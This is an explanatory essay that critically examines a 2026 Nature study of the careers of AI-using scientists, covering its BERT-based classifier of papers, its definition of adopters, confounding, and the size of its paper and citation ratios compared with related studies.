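# Career gains of AI-using scientists in the January 2026 Nature study

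## The study and how it defines an AI-using scientist

In January 2026 the journal *Nature* published *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, a statistical study of AI and the careers of natural scientists. Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu and Yong Li, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and James Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, compared the careers of millions of scientists, divided into those whose papers show some use of AI and those whose papers show none. They found that scientists in the AI group publish 3.02 times more papers a year, receive 4.84 times more citations (references to their work in later papers) and lead their first research project 1.37 years earlier. "Times more" here means "times as many", the wording a University of Chicago summary uses for the first figure.

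Hao and colleagues are inconsistent about whether AI caused these gaps. In their discussion, they write that AI adoption "helps individual scientists publish 3.02 times more papers", but a few paragraphs later they concede that they "cannot fully identify the causal linkage" between adoption and impact. Some reporters left out this caveat. AAP's news agency report, *AI is boosting scientific careers but shrinking studies*, introduced the figures as the technology's "impact". Brown (2026), in *Using AI gives researchers a career boost*, wrote that the study compared adopters with "comparable researchers", but the headline figures compare all adopters with all non-adopters, regardless of their earlier records.

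*AI Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier manuscript version of the study, also made a fairer comparison by matching AI users with non-users who had similar early careers. The gaps were far smaller, at about 24% in annual citations and 10% in annual papers. How the study defined AI and AI users helps explain why the two sets of numbers can differ so much.

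### The papers

The data come from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work that listed 265.7 million papers in March 2025. Hao and colleagues kept English-language journal and conference papers from 1980 to 2025 and dropped any with an incomplete title or abstract. They then kept only papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology, which left 41,298,433.

OpenAlex attaches several topics to each paper, and Hao and colleagues traced every topic back to its parent discipline, so a paper can belong to more than one. The counts for the six disciplines add up to about 59 million, with some papers counted more than once. Medicine accounts for 24.3 million papers and biology for 18.4 million, while physics, the next largest, has 5.1 million, so the average "natural scientist" in this study is much more likely to work in medicine or biology than in physics.

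Hao and colleagues excluded computer science and mathematics because people in those fields invent AI methods, and the study was meant to be about scientists who apply them to something else. But the exclusion is incomplete. When the team looked for training examples, it found 26,165 papers from eight dedicated AI journals and conferences that also carried a topic from one of the six disciplines. A machine-learning researcher with one paper that OpenAlex tags as biology can therefore enter the data as a natural scientist.

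### How the classifier flags a paper

Hao and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which papers used AI, since nobody could read all 41 million. The usual shortcut is to search for key terms, but someone has to choose the terms, and the vocabulary of AI has changed a good deal since 1980. To build the classifier, the researchers fine-tuned BERT, a Google language model that had already learned the patterns of general English, by training it further on labeled examples.

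The researchers trained one copy of the model on titles and another on abstracts. The training had two stages. Each copy estimates the probability that a paper involves AI, and the average of the two estimates determines how the paper is classified.

In the first stage, the positive examples were the 26,165 papers from the eight AI venues, which include *Nature Machine Intelligence* and the International Conference on Machine Learning. The negative examples were 291,035 papers, a random 1% of the remaining papers in the six disciplines. Because negatives outnumbered positives by eleven to one, the team resampled the positives until the two sets were balanced. It held back a tenth of the data to choose the best-performing version of the model.

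In the second stage, Hao and colleagues used the first classifier to find more AI venues. They ran it over all of OpenAlex and averaged the probabilities for each journal and conference. They kept the venues that averaged above 80% and had more than 100 papers, and added any venue with "machine learning" or "artificial intelligence" in its name. They then retrained the models on the resulting 31,311 positive examples and 231,258 negative examples. The final classifier combines the best models from both stages.

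In both stages, a training paper's label depends on where it was published. No one read the papers to check whether they used AI. If the random 1% included a chemistry journal paper that used a neural network, it would have been labeled as research without AI. There cannot have been many such errors, since at the rate of AI use the study eventually found, they would affect about 1,700 of the 231,258 negative examples. But the classifier was meant to find such papers, so it needed a test against human judgment.

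### The expert check

Hao and colleagues recruited twelve people with AI research experience to check 1,320 papers, 220 from each discipline. Three of them labelled each paper as AI or not AI without seeing the classifier's answer, and the majority decided. They agreed almost perfectly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.964. On this measure, 0 means raters agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree.

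That figure shows that the experts shared an idea of what AI is, as might be expected from their similar backgrounds. In the supplement to the manuscript, Hao and colleagues list all twelve as electrical engineers or computer scientists, one with a second background in physics and another in biology. A panel of medical statisticians might have agreed just as closely on a different definition of AI.

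Against the experts' labels the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.875. F1 combines two quantities. Precision is the share of flagged papers that really are AI papers, and recall is the share of real AI papers that the classifier flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A classifier with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.85 would have an F1 score of about 0.87. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a classifier that flags every paper has perfect recall but still scores badly if AI papers are rare. Hao and colleagues report F1 for each discipline and period (the lowest score for a period is 0.852, for 1980 to 2014), but they don't report precision and recall separately. In one error they show, the classifier flagged a paper on communicating "deep uncertainty" in climate assessments, apparently because "deep" and "representing"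 are common words in AI research.

The classifier flagged 310,957 papers in the full collection, or 0.75%, which the study calls AI-augmented papers. When so few papers use AI, even a low rate of false alarms can mean that many of the flagged papers don't use it. The table shows the results for 100,000 papers if 0.75% truly use AI and a classifier catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. Its last column applies the same classifier to a collection in which 40% of papers use AI.

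| | 0.75% use AI | 40% use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that use AI | 750 | 40,000 |
| Caught | 675 | 36,000 |
| Other papers wrongly flagged | 496 | 300 |
| Share of flags that are right | 58% | 99% |
| F1 | 0.70 | 0.94 |

The classifier is equally good in both columns. Only the mix of papers differs, so an F1 score means little unless the reader knows the mix it was calculated on.

Hao and colleagues describe the 1,320 papers as a random sample, but the published scores rule out a purely random draw, which would have contained about ten AI papers. For one group of 60 medical papers from before 2015, the F1 score is 0.978. That score requires at least 22 correct flags and one error, so at least 22 of the 60 were AI papers, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. The team must have enriched the sample with AI papers in some way. This is sensible, since ten would be too few to test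 anything, but they do not explain in the supplement how they did it.

What the F1 score of 0.875 shows about the full collection depends on how the study chose its sample. If it drew some papers from those flagged and some from the rest, precision (the share of flags that are right) should be roughly the same in the full collection as in the sample. An F1 of 0.875 requires a precision of at least 78%, so most of the 310,957 flags would be right. If the study enriched the sample in another way, such as by picking papers on likely topics, the score doesn't set a minimum precision for the full collection.

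The 58% in the table describes a hypothetical classifier, not the one used in the study. The hypothetical classifier would flag 1.17% of all papers. The study's classifier flagged only 0.75%, so its false-alarm rate on ordinary papers must be below 0.75%. Even a rate that low could still matter, because each tenth of a percentage point of false alarms adds about 41,000 wrongly flagged papers, or 13% of all those flagged.

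Scientists with more papers are more likely to be mistakenly classified as AI users, because each paper is another chance for a false alarm. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per paper, a scientist with ten papers has about a 1% chance of being misclassified, compared with about 18% for a scientist with 200 papers. Random errors would make the career gaps between the two groups look smaller than they are, but these uneven errors may not have that effect.

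### What "AI" covers

Very little of this study is about chatbots, though many readers in 2026 will think of them when they read "scientists who use AI". Hao and colleagues divide their period into three eras: conventional machine learning from 1980 to 2014, deep learning from 2015 to 2022, and generative AI from 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. Only 4.8 million of the 41.3 million papers, about 12%, date from the generative AI era.

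The team counted technical phrases in the flagged papers' abstracts to see which methods they used. In the first era, the most common were artificial neural networks, support vector machines (which learn a boundary between two classes of data, such as healthy and diseased tissue) and principal component analysis (which condenses many overlapping measurements into a few summary variables). Statisticians had used principal component analysis for decades before 1980, usually without calling it AI. In the deep-learning era, convolutional neural networks, the standard tool for recognising images, became the most common method and have remained so since. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, ranked sixth in 2023, fourth in 2024 and third in the part of 2025 covered by the data.

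Hao and colleagues define AI use broadly. One of the examples they present as a correct identification is a 2006 brain-imaging paper on the networks that are active when people lie at rest in a scanner. Their classifier picked out the phrase "independent component analysis", which refers to a statistical method for separating mixed signals, and the paper's authors count as using AI under the study's definition.

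Hao and colleagues' flag is also a yes or no that doesn't distinguish between the roles AI can play in a paper. A paper that trains a new network to read mammograms counts the same as one that runs an off-the-shelf package on old survey data, and an essay on whether doctors should trust chatbots could well be flagged too. Ding and Lawson built a different classifier, from GPT-4 and a version of BERT for scientific text, that sorts papers by whether they develop new AI, adapt it to a field, use it as a tool, or only discuss it.

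The classifier misses AI use that a paper's title or abstract doesn't mention, a limit that Hao and colleagues acknowledge. A geologist who has ChatGPT summarise the literature and edit the prose, for example, has no reason to say so in an abstract. This kind of use is now very common. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly half of the scientists surveyed said they use some form of AI every day. In the same study's Gemini conversations, researchers used language models for general analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) examined more than half a million scientific messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages.

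The study classifies that geologist as a scientist without AI. This hardly matters for most of the period, because there was no chatbot use to miss. In the most recent years, though, the comparison group includes people who use AI heavily. If AI does help careers, their presence would narrow the measured gap.

### From papers to scientists

The headline figures are about people, so Hao and colleagues used the flagged papers to classify scientists. They count a scientist as an AI scientist if he or she has published at least one AI-augmented paper, regardless of position in the author list.

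The label therefore applies to anyone who co-authored an AI-augmented paper, whether or not they used AI themselves. In a hospital study, for example, a statistician might train a model to predict heart failure while two physicians recruit the patients, a nurse collects the records and the head of department secures the funding. If the abstract mentions the model, all five count as AI-adopting scientists, though only the statistician worked on it. A team of this size is typical, since AI-augmented papers in the data have between five and six authors on average.

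A scientist counts as AI-using under the study's Methods if they have ever published a flagged paper. The label therefore groups a biologist with one flagged paper out of a hundred with a biologist whose every paper depends on machine learning. It also doesn't show whether a scientist had published a flagged paper before their career gains.

The study's identification of individual researchers is also imperfect. OpenAlex uses software to match papers to authors by comparing institutions, co-authors and citations. When it merges two researchers who share a name, they appear as one unusually productive scientist, who is more likely to have a flagged paper because both people's work is counted. The comparison of papers and citations covers 5,377,346 researchers, too many to check by hand.

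### Selection, confounding and reverse causation

Even if every flag were correct and every label fair, the AI group could still be ahead for reasons unrelated to the effects of using AI.

The broadest of these reasons is selection, which means that the groups differ because different kinds of people enter them. Graduate students who already program well are more likely to try machine learning, and they might have written more papers than their classmates even without using it.

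Whether a scientist adopts AI often depends on a confounder, a factor that also affects how their career goes. A rich laboratory, for example, can hire a data scientist and also pay for more experiments, staff and conference travel. Its members will tend both to adopt AI and to publish a lot, so anyone who simply compares adopters with other scientists will credit AI with gains that came from the money.

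Reverse causation would mean that success leads to AI use. A machine-learning group that needs a partner in crystallography will probably write to a crystallographer it has heard of. If that well-known crystallographer joins the project and appears on the paper, they count as an AI-adopting scientist, although they already had many citations before the invitation.

The study covers 41 million papers and more than five million researchers, so the gaps are very unlikely to be a fluke of sampling. Its tiny p-values show only that. A larger sample does not reduce the bias from a confounder, but only makes the biased estimate more precise.

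Hao and colleagues did test a few outside influences, but their aim was to explain why AI research clusters in certain topics. Across 1,883 topics, they found almost no link between how readily funders support AI papers on a topic and how common AI is there. This topic-level result is only weak evidence about laboratories, because two groups working on the same protein can have very different budgets.

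In the study, AI is more common in topics whose papers often mention data and datasets, with a correlation of 0.24 in the machine-learning era, 0.36 in the deep-learning era and 0.43 in the most recent one. Scientists who work where data are plentiful may also be able to finish papers faster, with or without AI. If so, plentiful data is a confounder, and these correlations already show its link to AI use.

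## Three times the papers and nearly five times the citations

Hao and colleagues split 5,377,346 researchers into AI-adopting scientists and everyone else, then calculated the average number of papers and citations per person per year in each group. They divided the adopters' averages by those of the other group, which gave ratios of 3.02 for papers and 4.84 for citations. Both averages were higher for adopters in all six disciplines.

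Physicists who adopted AI averaged 183 citations a year and other physicists averaged 51, according to Physics World's *Using AI boosts scientific productivity and career prospects, finds study* (2026). The ratio is about 3.6, below the overall ratio of 4.84.

A few people receive a large share of all citations, so averages like these can be far from the typical scientist's count. If nine physicists receive 10 citations a year and a tenth receives 420, they also average 51. In their supplement, Hao and colleagues compared the two groups at several percentiles. Adopters were ahead there too, so a few highly cited scientists don't account for the whole gap. But 4.84 is a ratio of averages, so a typical adopter may not have 4.84 times the citations of a typical non-adopter.

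Hao and colleagues don't fully explain who these researchers are. They give the number 5,377,346 with their charts of papers and citations, but they write in the supplement that the main analysis covered 2.3 million scientists with complete careers, which excludes anyone still publishing after 2022. Even the larger group looks like a selection. Papers without AI have 6.9 authors on average, so 41.3 million papers have about 280 million places in their author lists. Filling those places with 5.4 million people would require an average of more than 50 papers per person. The team probably left out many occasional authors, but its Methods section describes no such filter for this comparison.

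### Reading "3.02 times more"

By "3.02 times more papers", Hao and colleagues almost certainly mean 3.02 times as many, although the literal meaning is 4.02 times as many. The University of Chicago summary uses "times as many", but gives the citation ratio as 4.85 instead of 4.84. Zhao (2026), in *AI has supercharged scientists—but may have shrunk science*, also used "times as many" for both ratios, and the press summary in Scimex's *AI tools help scientists' careers advance at the expense of scientific exploration* has "3 times as much". So if the average non-adopter published one paper a year, the average adopter published about three.

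Zhao also wrote that adopters got these papers and citations "over their careers", whereas the study's ratios are annual. A career total also depends on how long the career lasts. Someone who publishes two papers a year for thirty years ends up with six times as many as someone who publishes at the same rate for five.

### How much of the citation gap goes with publishing more

People with more papers have more work for others to cite, so the two ratios overlap. Dividing one by the other separates them:

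4.84 ÷ 3.02 = 1.60

Adopters, in other words, publish about three times as many papers and receive about 1.6 times as many citations for each one. Because the two factors multiply, logarithms are a convenient way to give each its share of the gap:

ln 3.02 ÷ ln 4.84 = 1.105 ÷ 1.577 = 0.70

About 70% of the citation gap therefore goes with publishing more, and about 30% with more citations per paper.

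With plain subtraction, the share of the citation gap attributed to extra papers depends on which factor is adjusted first. For example, if non-adopters average 100 citations a year and adopters 484, the gap is 384. Raising non-adopters to the adopters' number of papers first would bring them to 302 citations, so the extra papers would account for 202 of the 384, or 53%. Raising their citations per paper first would bring them to only 160, so the extra papers would account for the other 324, or 84%. On a logarithmic scale, the order makes no difference.

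The 70% is still rough because a scientist's citations in a given year go to everything they have ever published, while the paper count covers only that year's new work. A biologist who wrote forty papers before 2015 and now writes one a year still collects citations for the first forty. If adopters and non-adopters differ in how much older work they have, part of the 1.60 reflects that difference rather than how well their papers do.

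Some of the extra citations per paper may also come from publishing more, because a scientist who publishes a lot becomes better known and has more earlier papers to cite in each new one.

This arithmetic doesn't show what caused either factor, but an explanation for the 3.02-fold difference in papers would also explain most of the 4.84-fold difference in citations.

### Why prolific scientists end up in the AI group

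Even if AI had no effect on anyone's output, prolific scientists would be more likely to be counted in the AI group, because each paper is another chance to be flagged, correctly or by mistake. Even a perfect classifier wouldn't prevent this, since the correct flags would remain.

An invented example gives a sense of how large the effect can be. Take 10,000 scientists. Nine in ten write 5 papers in ten years, and one in ten writes 50. Every paper has a 0.75% chance of a flag, which is the overall rate in the study, no matter who writes it. AI does nothing for anyone's productivity. The chance that a scientist with *n* papers has at least one flagged paper is:

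1 − (1 − 0.0075)ⁿ

| | Scientists with 5 papers | Scientists with 50 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of scientists | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance of at least one flag | 3.7% | 31.4% |
| In the AI group | 332 | 314 |
| In the other group | 8,668 | 686 |

Prolific scientists make up a tenth of this population but almost half of its AI group. As a result, the AI group averages about 27 papers over the ten years and the other group about 8. The ratio is 3.2, even though AI has no effect in this population.

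The close match with the study's 3.02 isn't meaningful, because the result depends on the invented paper counts. If the prolific tenth wrote 20 papers each instead of 50, the ratio would be only about 1.5.

What matters is how unevenly scientists publish. As long as flags are rare, a scientist's chance of having one is roughly proportional to his or her number of papers, and the ratio between the groups is approximately:

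1 + (*s* ÷ *m*)²

Here *m* is the average number of papers per scientist and *s* is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the numbers spread around that average. If everyone published the same amount, *s* would be zero and the ratio would be 1. In the example, *m* is 9.5 and *s* is 13.5, which gives a ratio of about 3.0, close to the exact 3.2.

The example also exaggerates the counting problem because it spreads AI papers evenly over all scientists. In reality, some scientists build their work around machine learning and many never use it. At the opposite extreme, 0.75% of scientists would use AI in every paper and nobody else would use it. If those scientists were no more prolific than their colleagues to begin with, the counting problem would disappear and the ratio would be 1. The real pattern is somewhere between these extremes, and the closer it is to a few committed users,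 the less of the 3.02 comes from counting.

Counting also can't easily account for the whole citation gap. If every paper in the example attracted the same number of citations, the AI group would have 3.2 times the papers and 3.2 times the citations, which would leave the remaining factor of 1.60 unexplained. To explain it, prolific scientists would also have to write better-cited papers, or AI papers would have to attract more citations for some other reason.

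However, long careers create a citation gap of their own. At the same 0.75% rate, a scientist who publishes one paper a year has about a 2% chance of being flagged after three years and a 20% chance after thirty. The annual output is the same, but the veteran has ten times as many papers collecting citations.

When a scientist worked also affects the comparison. The share of papers using AI has grown enormously since 1980, so a chemist who retired in 1995 had very little chance of adopting it. Author teams have also grown, which puts each scientist's name on more papers. Pooling all 45 years therefore tends to put more recent scientists, who work in larger teams, in the AI group.

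Researchers could measure the counting problem directly by picking papers at random, matching the real number of AI papers in each discipline and year, treating them as the AI papers and recomputing both ratios. Any gap would have nothing to do with AI. Hao and colleagues report no such test. In their other checks, the paper ratio fell from 3.02 to 2.40 among scientists who published for at least five years in a row, and to about 1.10 in the matched comparison. These drops are consistent with much of the 3.02 reflecting how much people publish regardless of AI.

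### Adopters for a year or for a career

The size of the problem also depends on how long the AI label lasts. Under the one-paper rule in the Methods section, the label applies to a scientist's whole career. But Hao and colleagues state that rule for the 2,282,029 careers they followed to study promotion, and they give no separate rule for the annual comparison of papers and citations.

The study's figures on the spread of AI fit a rule under which researchers remain labeled as adopters after their first AI-augmented paper. In geology, the share of papers using AI rose about 11-fold between 1980 and 2025, while the share of researchers adopting AI rose about 135-fold. If geologists counted as adopters only in years when they published an AI-augmented paper, the two shares should have grown at more similar rates, although larger teams and higher output would have pushed the researchers' share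 up somewhat faster. A lasting label would explain the difference, because adopters would accumulate. This evidence is indirect and concerns a different chart, but it is consistent with the stated rule.

The example above assumes that scientists keep the AI label for their whole careers. Suppose instead that they count in the AI group only in years when they have a flagged paper. If the scientists with 5 papers publish one every other year and the prolific ones publish five every year, the AI group averages 3.1 papers in any one year.

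The non-AI group's average depends on whether it includes people who published nothing that year. If it does, the group averages 0.93 papers and the ratio is 3.3, slightly higher than before. Someone who published nothing can't have an AI paper, so including these people lowers only the non-AI average. Without them, that average is 1.7 papers and the ratio falls to 1.8. An annual label therefore reduces the problem only if the study also dropped years without papers, and the Methods section doesn't specify whether it did.

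### Co-authors who never used AI

Every co-author of a flagged paper counts as an adopter, which makes the counting problem worse for people with many collaborators. The clearest case is the head of a large laboratory, who is often the last author on everything the group publishes. If one of fifteen doctoral students trains a neural network, the head counts as an adopter, and the other fourteen students' papers raise the AI group's average.

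Authors on AI-augmented papers in the study are, on the whole, more senior. These papers average 3.58 established scientists, meaning people who have already been last author on a paper, and 1.99 junior ones, compared with 4.01 and 2.89 on other papers. Established scientists thus make up 64% of the authors on AI papers and 58% on the rest. They have usually had more time to build up papers and citations, so even this modest difference would raise the AI group's averages.

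Particle physics is an extreme case, because its largest experiments list thousands of authors on a single paper. One flagged paper with 3,000 authors can create as many adopters as about 540 AI papers of average size, and each of those people may appear on dozens of papers a year. Hao and colleagues mention no cap on team size. Collaborations like these may also partly explain why even physicists who don't use AI average 51 citations a year.

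Labelling every co-author as an AI user can also make the ratios too small. If AI does speed up the people who use it, averaging them with colleagues who only supplied blood samples or secured the grant understates their gain. We can't tell from an author list alone which of the two errors is larger.

Contribution statements, in which authors set out who did what, could identify the person who did the analysis in an AI paper, but Hao and colleagues don't report using them that way. They used a collection of these statements to check their definition of a project leader, and found that junior scientists mostly run experiments and analyse data, while their share of conceptual work rises as they approach their first project.

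### The case for a real effect

AI probably still helps the people who use it. Chemistry World's *AI research tools benefit individual scientists but may slow scientific progress* lists three ways it can help: finding patterns in large datasets, automating parts of high-throughput experiments (which run many tests at once) and helping with writing. In an interview with Brown, Evans called the first of these pulling "needles from haystacks", meaning that AI finds faint statistical patterns that people would struggle to detect on their own. This can give a scientist a publishable result from data that would otherwise have yielded nothing.

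AI can save a lot of time, money and labor on a single task. For example, a biologist who needs a protein's three-dimensional structure can start from AlphaFold's prediction instead of growing crystals and measuring them.

But tools this powerful tend to be narrow. Xu told Brown that when he asks lecture audiences whether AlphaFold would help their research, few people raise their hands, but 80 to 90% do when he asks about an AI that works like a junior PhD student. A show of hands is only informal evidence, but AI tools were mostly the narrow kind for most of the period the study covers.

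Hao and colleagues suggest that the gains probably come from better modelling and prediction of data in each field, which leads to higher scores on recognised benchmarks. A benchmark is a shared test, such as a set of labelled medical scans, that researchers use to compare their methods. Beating the previous best score gives a team a clear result to publish, and later teams that use the same benchmark have a reason to cite it. This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test it, and it seems to explain the extra citations better than the threefold increase in papers.

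AI would have to speed up research a great deal to explain the ratio of 3.02 by itself. Suppose data analysis takes up 40% of the work on a paper and AI halves it. Each paper then takes 80% as much work as before, so a scientist working the same hours can finish 25% more papers. To finish 3.02 times as many, AI would have to remove two-thirds of all the work, which includes experiments, patient recruitment and revisions after peer review. That would have to be the average across everything an adopter publishes, including papers that don't use AI, since a scientist counts as an adopter even if only one in a hundred of their papers uses it.

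Smaller teams don't explain the difference either. The University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise* summarises the result as "three times more papers with fewer authors", which joins two separate findings. The 3.02 figure covers all the papers that adopters publish, while the finding about smaller teams applies only to AI-augmented papers, which average 5.6 authors against 6.9 for the rest. If four people can now produce a paper that used to take five, and each still spends as much time on it, their laboratory will produce more papers, but each person's count will stay the same because each paper has fewer names on it.

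A more promising explanation is demand for AI skills. A statistician who can train a reliable model may be useful to ten research groups in a hospital and end up as a co-author with all of them. That would be a career gain from learning AI, possibly a large one, even if no project went faster. This demand should increase the number of papers on which the specialist is neither first nor last author, whereas faster work on the specialist's own projects should increase the number of first-author papers. Hao and colleagues don't break down their paper counts by author position, so we can't use the 3.02 figure to distinguish between the two explanations.

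## Why papers that use AI are cited more

Scientists who use AI receive 4.84 times as many citations as those who don't. Their larger output doesn't fully explain this, because they also receive about 1.6 times as many citations per paper. Hao and colleagues counted the citations that each of the 27,405,011 papers with complete reference records received each year after publication. On average, AI-augmented papers received 98.70% more citations a year than other papers.

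In the study's chart, papers that use AI and papers that don't both average fewer than 3.5 citations in every year, so a near-doubling adds only one or two citations a year for the average paper.

Hao and colleagues compared papers at the same age, but they describe no adjustment for discipline or publication year. Most AI papers are recent, while many of the others are older, going back to 1980. Scientists now publish more papers with longer reference lists, so a recent paper tends to collect more citations by its fifth year than a 1985 paper did, whether or not it used AI. AI papers also led in each of the three eras separately, but the first era lasts 35 years and AI papers cluster towards its end, so publication year could still affect that comparison.

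### Where the extra citations go

A few AI papers account for most of the citation advantage. Hao and colleagues report in their supplement that at the cutoff for the top 1% of papers, AI papers had 152.39% more citations than other papers, but at the cutoff for the top 5% they had only 48.27% more. The groups hardly differ at the bottom, where the share of papers with fewer than three citations in a year was 2.49% lower for AI papers. The top 22% of AI papers collect 80% of all citations to AI papers. A scientist who publishes an ordinary AI paper therefore shouldn't expect twice the citations.

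Hao and colleagues also checked whether review articles, which often attract many citations, explained the result. They kept only items that OpenAlex labels as articles and dropped titles containing "review" or "survey", which removed 9.26% of the papers. AI papers were still cited more, although the supplement gives no new percentage.

Another check separated core citations, where the later paper builds on the earlier one, from passing mentions. AI papers received 98.70% more core citations, the same figure, to two decimals, as for all citations. For the two to match exactly, core citations would have to make up the same share of the total in both groups. A copying error seems at least as likely, so it would be unwise to count this result as independent confirmation.

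AI papers also appear more often in prominent journals. Journal Citation Reports, a commercial ranking, sorts journals into quarters by how often other papers cite them. Hao and colleagues report that AI papers' share of all papers is 18.60% higher in the top quarter and 1.59% higher in the next. Their wording leaves the baseline unclear, but their chart compares each quarter with the share across all journals. If AI papers made up 0.75% of papers in all journals, they would make up about 0.89% of those in top-quarter journals.

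### Two studies with tighter comparisons

Gao and Wang (2024), in *Quantifying the use and potential benefits of artificial intelligence in scientific research*, had already reported that papers using AI were cited more, based on 74.6 million publications from 1960 to 2019. They counted a paper as using AI if its title or abstract contained a phrase from a curated list, such as "deep learning". They divided science into 292 fields and defined a hit as a paper in the top 5% for total citations in its field and year.

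AI papers were more likely to be hits in 18 of 19 disciplines. The average ratio was 1.816 (95% confidence interval 1.547 to 2.086), so if 5% of other papers are hits, about 9% of AI papers are. Each paper is compared only with others from its own field and year, which removes the timing problem in the 98.70% figure and most differences in how heavily fields cite. But the average gives philosophy as much weight as medicine. Gao and Wang called the premium "a correlation" that "does not imply causality" in the supplement to an earlier version, *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research* (2023), and noted that some of the papers may discuss AI without using it.

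Tan, Chen and Bu (2026), in *Translating AI into scientific impact*, looked at what papers cite instead of what their abstracts mention. Their sample contains 12.8 million papers from outside computer science, published between 2000 and 2024 by researchers at 360 institutions with a record in AI. They recorded whether each paper cited any AI work and what share of its references was AI work, then related both to citations over the next five years. Their model, a Poisson regression, holds constant the publication year, field, document type, length of the reference list, team size, number of institutions and the first author's h-index. (A scientist with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.)

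Papers that cited at least one AI paper received about 6.5% more citations than similar papers without AI references (coefficient 0.063). Each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of AI references was associated with about 6.9% more citations (coefficient 0.667 for the full share). In this type of model, a coefficient *b* corresponds to a change of e^*b* − 1.

The gain from a higher share doesn't continue indefinitely. When Tan and colleagues allowed for a curve, they got coefficients of 1.392 for the share and −1.268 for its square. Predicted citations therefore peak when about 55% of references are to AI work:

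1.392 ÷ (2 × 1.268) = 0.55

Even at that peak, the model predicts only about 47% more citations than for a paper with no AI references, roughly half the 98.70% premium that Hao and colleagues found. The two studies measure different things, since a paper can cite AI research without using AI, but the comparison suggests that much of the 98.70% comes from differences that Tan and colleagues held constant.

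Another, cruder check used the logarithm of citations, which gives less weight to the most cited papers. In that check, citing any AI work was associated with only about 1% more citations, which also suggests that a few very successful papers account for most of the premium.

The returns also differ between groups. The table gives the coefficients when the model includes both measures of AI referencing.

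| Papers | Citing any AI work | Share of AI references |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.032 | 0.571 |
| First author up to 5 years into career | −0.014 | 0.544 |
| First author 6 to 17 years in | 0.001 | 0.476 |
| First author 18 to 50 years in | 0.009 | 0.447 |
| Institutions with lowest AI capability | 0.003 | 0.463 |
| Second group | 0.022 | 0.663 |
| Third group | 0.040 | 0.525 |
| Institutions with highest AI capability | 0.047 | 0.501 |

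Early-career authors gain nothing from citing a little AI work, but they gain slightly more than senior authors from relying on it heavily. Tan and colleagues suggest, but don't directly test, that a senior scientist's AI references signal that he or she is keeping up, while a junior one has to show real skill.

They also emphasise that institutions in the middle of the AI ranking get the largest return from a high share of AI references. The evidence for this is weaker, because in their tests of the gap between the second group and the highest, the one-sided p-value ranges from 0.056 to 0.165 depending on the sample, always above the usual 0.05 threshold.

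In engineering, philosophy and sociology, papers that cite any AI work tend to be cited more than papers that cite none, while in several other fields they tend to be cited less. In engineering, economics and materials science, papers with a higher share of AI references tend to be cited less.

All these coefficients depend on a rough definition of AI work. Tan and colleagues used OpenAlex's category for artificial intelligence, whose 77 topics include "Solar Radiation and Photovoltaics" and "Seismology and Earthquake Studies". A geologist who cites an earthquake paper may therefore count as drawing on AI.

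### Authors, journals and citing fields

Well-known scientists attract citations whatever methods they use, so AI papers might be cited more because of who writes them. As a rough guide, each extra point of the first author's h-index goes with about 0.9% more citations in Tan and colleagues' model. Even if AI papers' first authors had an h-index 20 points higher than other first authors, a very large gap, the model would predict only about 20% more citations. Larger teams also get more citations, but AI papers have 1.33 fewer authors on average, which by the same model should lower their citations by nearly 10%.

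Gao and Wang also followed individual researchers and found that their hit rate tended to rise immediately after they began AI research. The increase was smaller for women and for researchers from underrepresented minorities. Comparing researchers' work with their own earlier work controls for lasting differences in talent or reputation, but not for changes that coincide with the start of AI research, such as a move to a richer laboratory or a new collaborator with an established following.

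Appearing more often in top-quarter journals can't explain much of the citation advantage either. Suppose half of all papers appear in those journals and receive four times as many citations as the rest. Increasing that share by 18.60%, to about 59%, would raise average citations by only 11%. AI papers may also do better within the top quarter, for instance by appearing in *Nature* more often, which the quartile figures wouldn't show.

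AI papers might instead draw readers from larger fields, above all computer science. Gao and Wang found that the share of citations from outside a paper's own discipline was 1.069 times as high for AI papers as for other papers, which is a small difference. If 40% of an ordinary paper's citations come from outside its discipline, about 43% of an AI paper's do. With the same number of citations from inside the discipline, the AI paper would have only 5% more in total.

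AI papers also do not seem to be concentrated in topics that already attracted many citations. Across 1,883 topics, Hao and colleagues found almost no correlation between the share of AI papers and the average citations of the non-AI papers on the same topic.

### A growing topic

Growth is a more serious rival, because a paper in an expanding area has more later papers to cite it. In biology, the share of papers using AI rose about 52-fold between 1980 and 2025, so AI papers multiplied about 9% a year faster than biology as a whole. If AI papers cited only AI papers, and other papers only each other, that growth by itself would give an AI paper about 55% more citations in its fifth year and 140% more in its tenth:

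1.092⁵ = 1.55 and 1.092¹⁰ = 2.41

The real effect must be smaller, since Hao and colleagues found that AI papers get most of their citations from non-AI papers. It could still be large, and Gao and Wang's comparison within fields doesn't remove it, because AI can grow faster than the rest of the same field. AI papers' yearly citations also climb faster than other papers' at first and drop faster after the peak, which is typical of a popular topic.

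Gao and Wang found that the citation premium was larger in fields where AI was rarer, with a correlation of −0.378. AI researchers citing one another doesn't easily explain this, because those fields have fewer AI papers to supply the citations. The larger premium could come from selection, if only unusually able or well-funded groups try AI where few others do, or from the novelty of a method that colleagues haven't seen before.

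Hao and colleagues compared AI with nanotechnology, another area that started small and then spread through biology, chemistry and physics. They identified nanotechnology papers by looking for "nano" in the title. These papers also had a citation advantage at first, but it disappeared as they aged, in both core and total citations. AI papers kept their advantage for as long as the study followed them.

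The fact that AI's lead didn't fade in the same way doesn't prove it was more than a passing fashion, because AI's boom hadn't ended when the data did. An AI paper from 1995 was 20 years old in 2015, when deep learning was taking off and many new researchers were looking for early work to cite. An old paper on a growing topic can keep its lead without being better than other papers from its time. The researchers also found the two groups differently. They used a language model to identify the AI papers, but found the others by searching for "nano", which also catches chemistry papers that merely measure something in nanoseconds.

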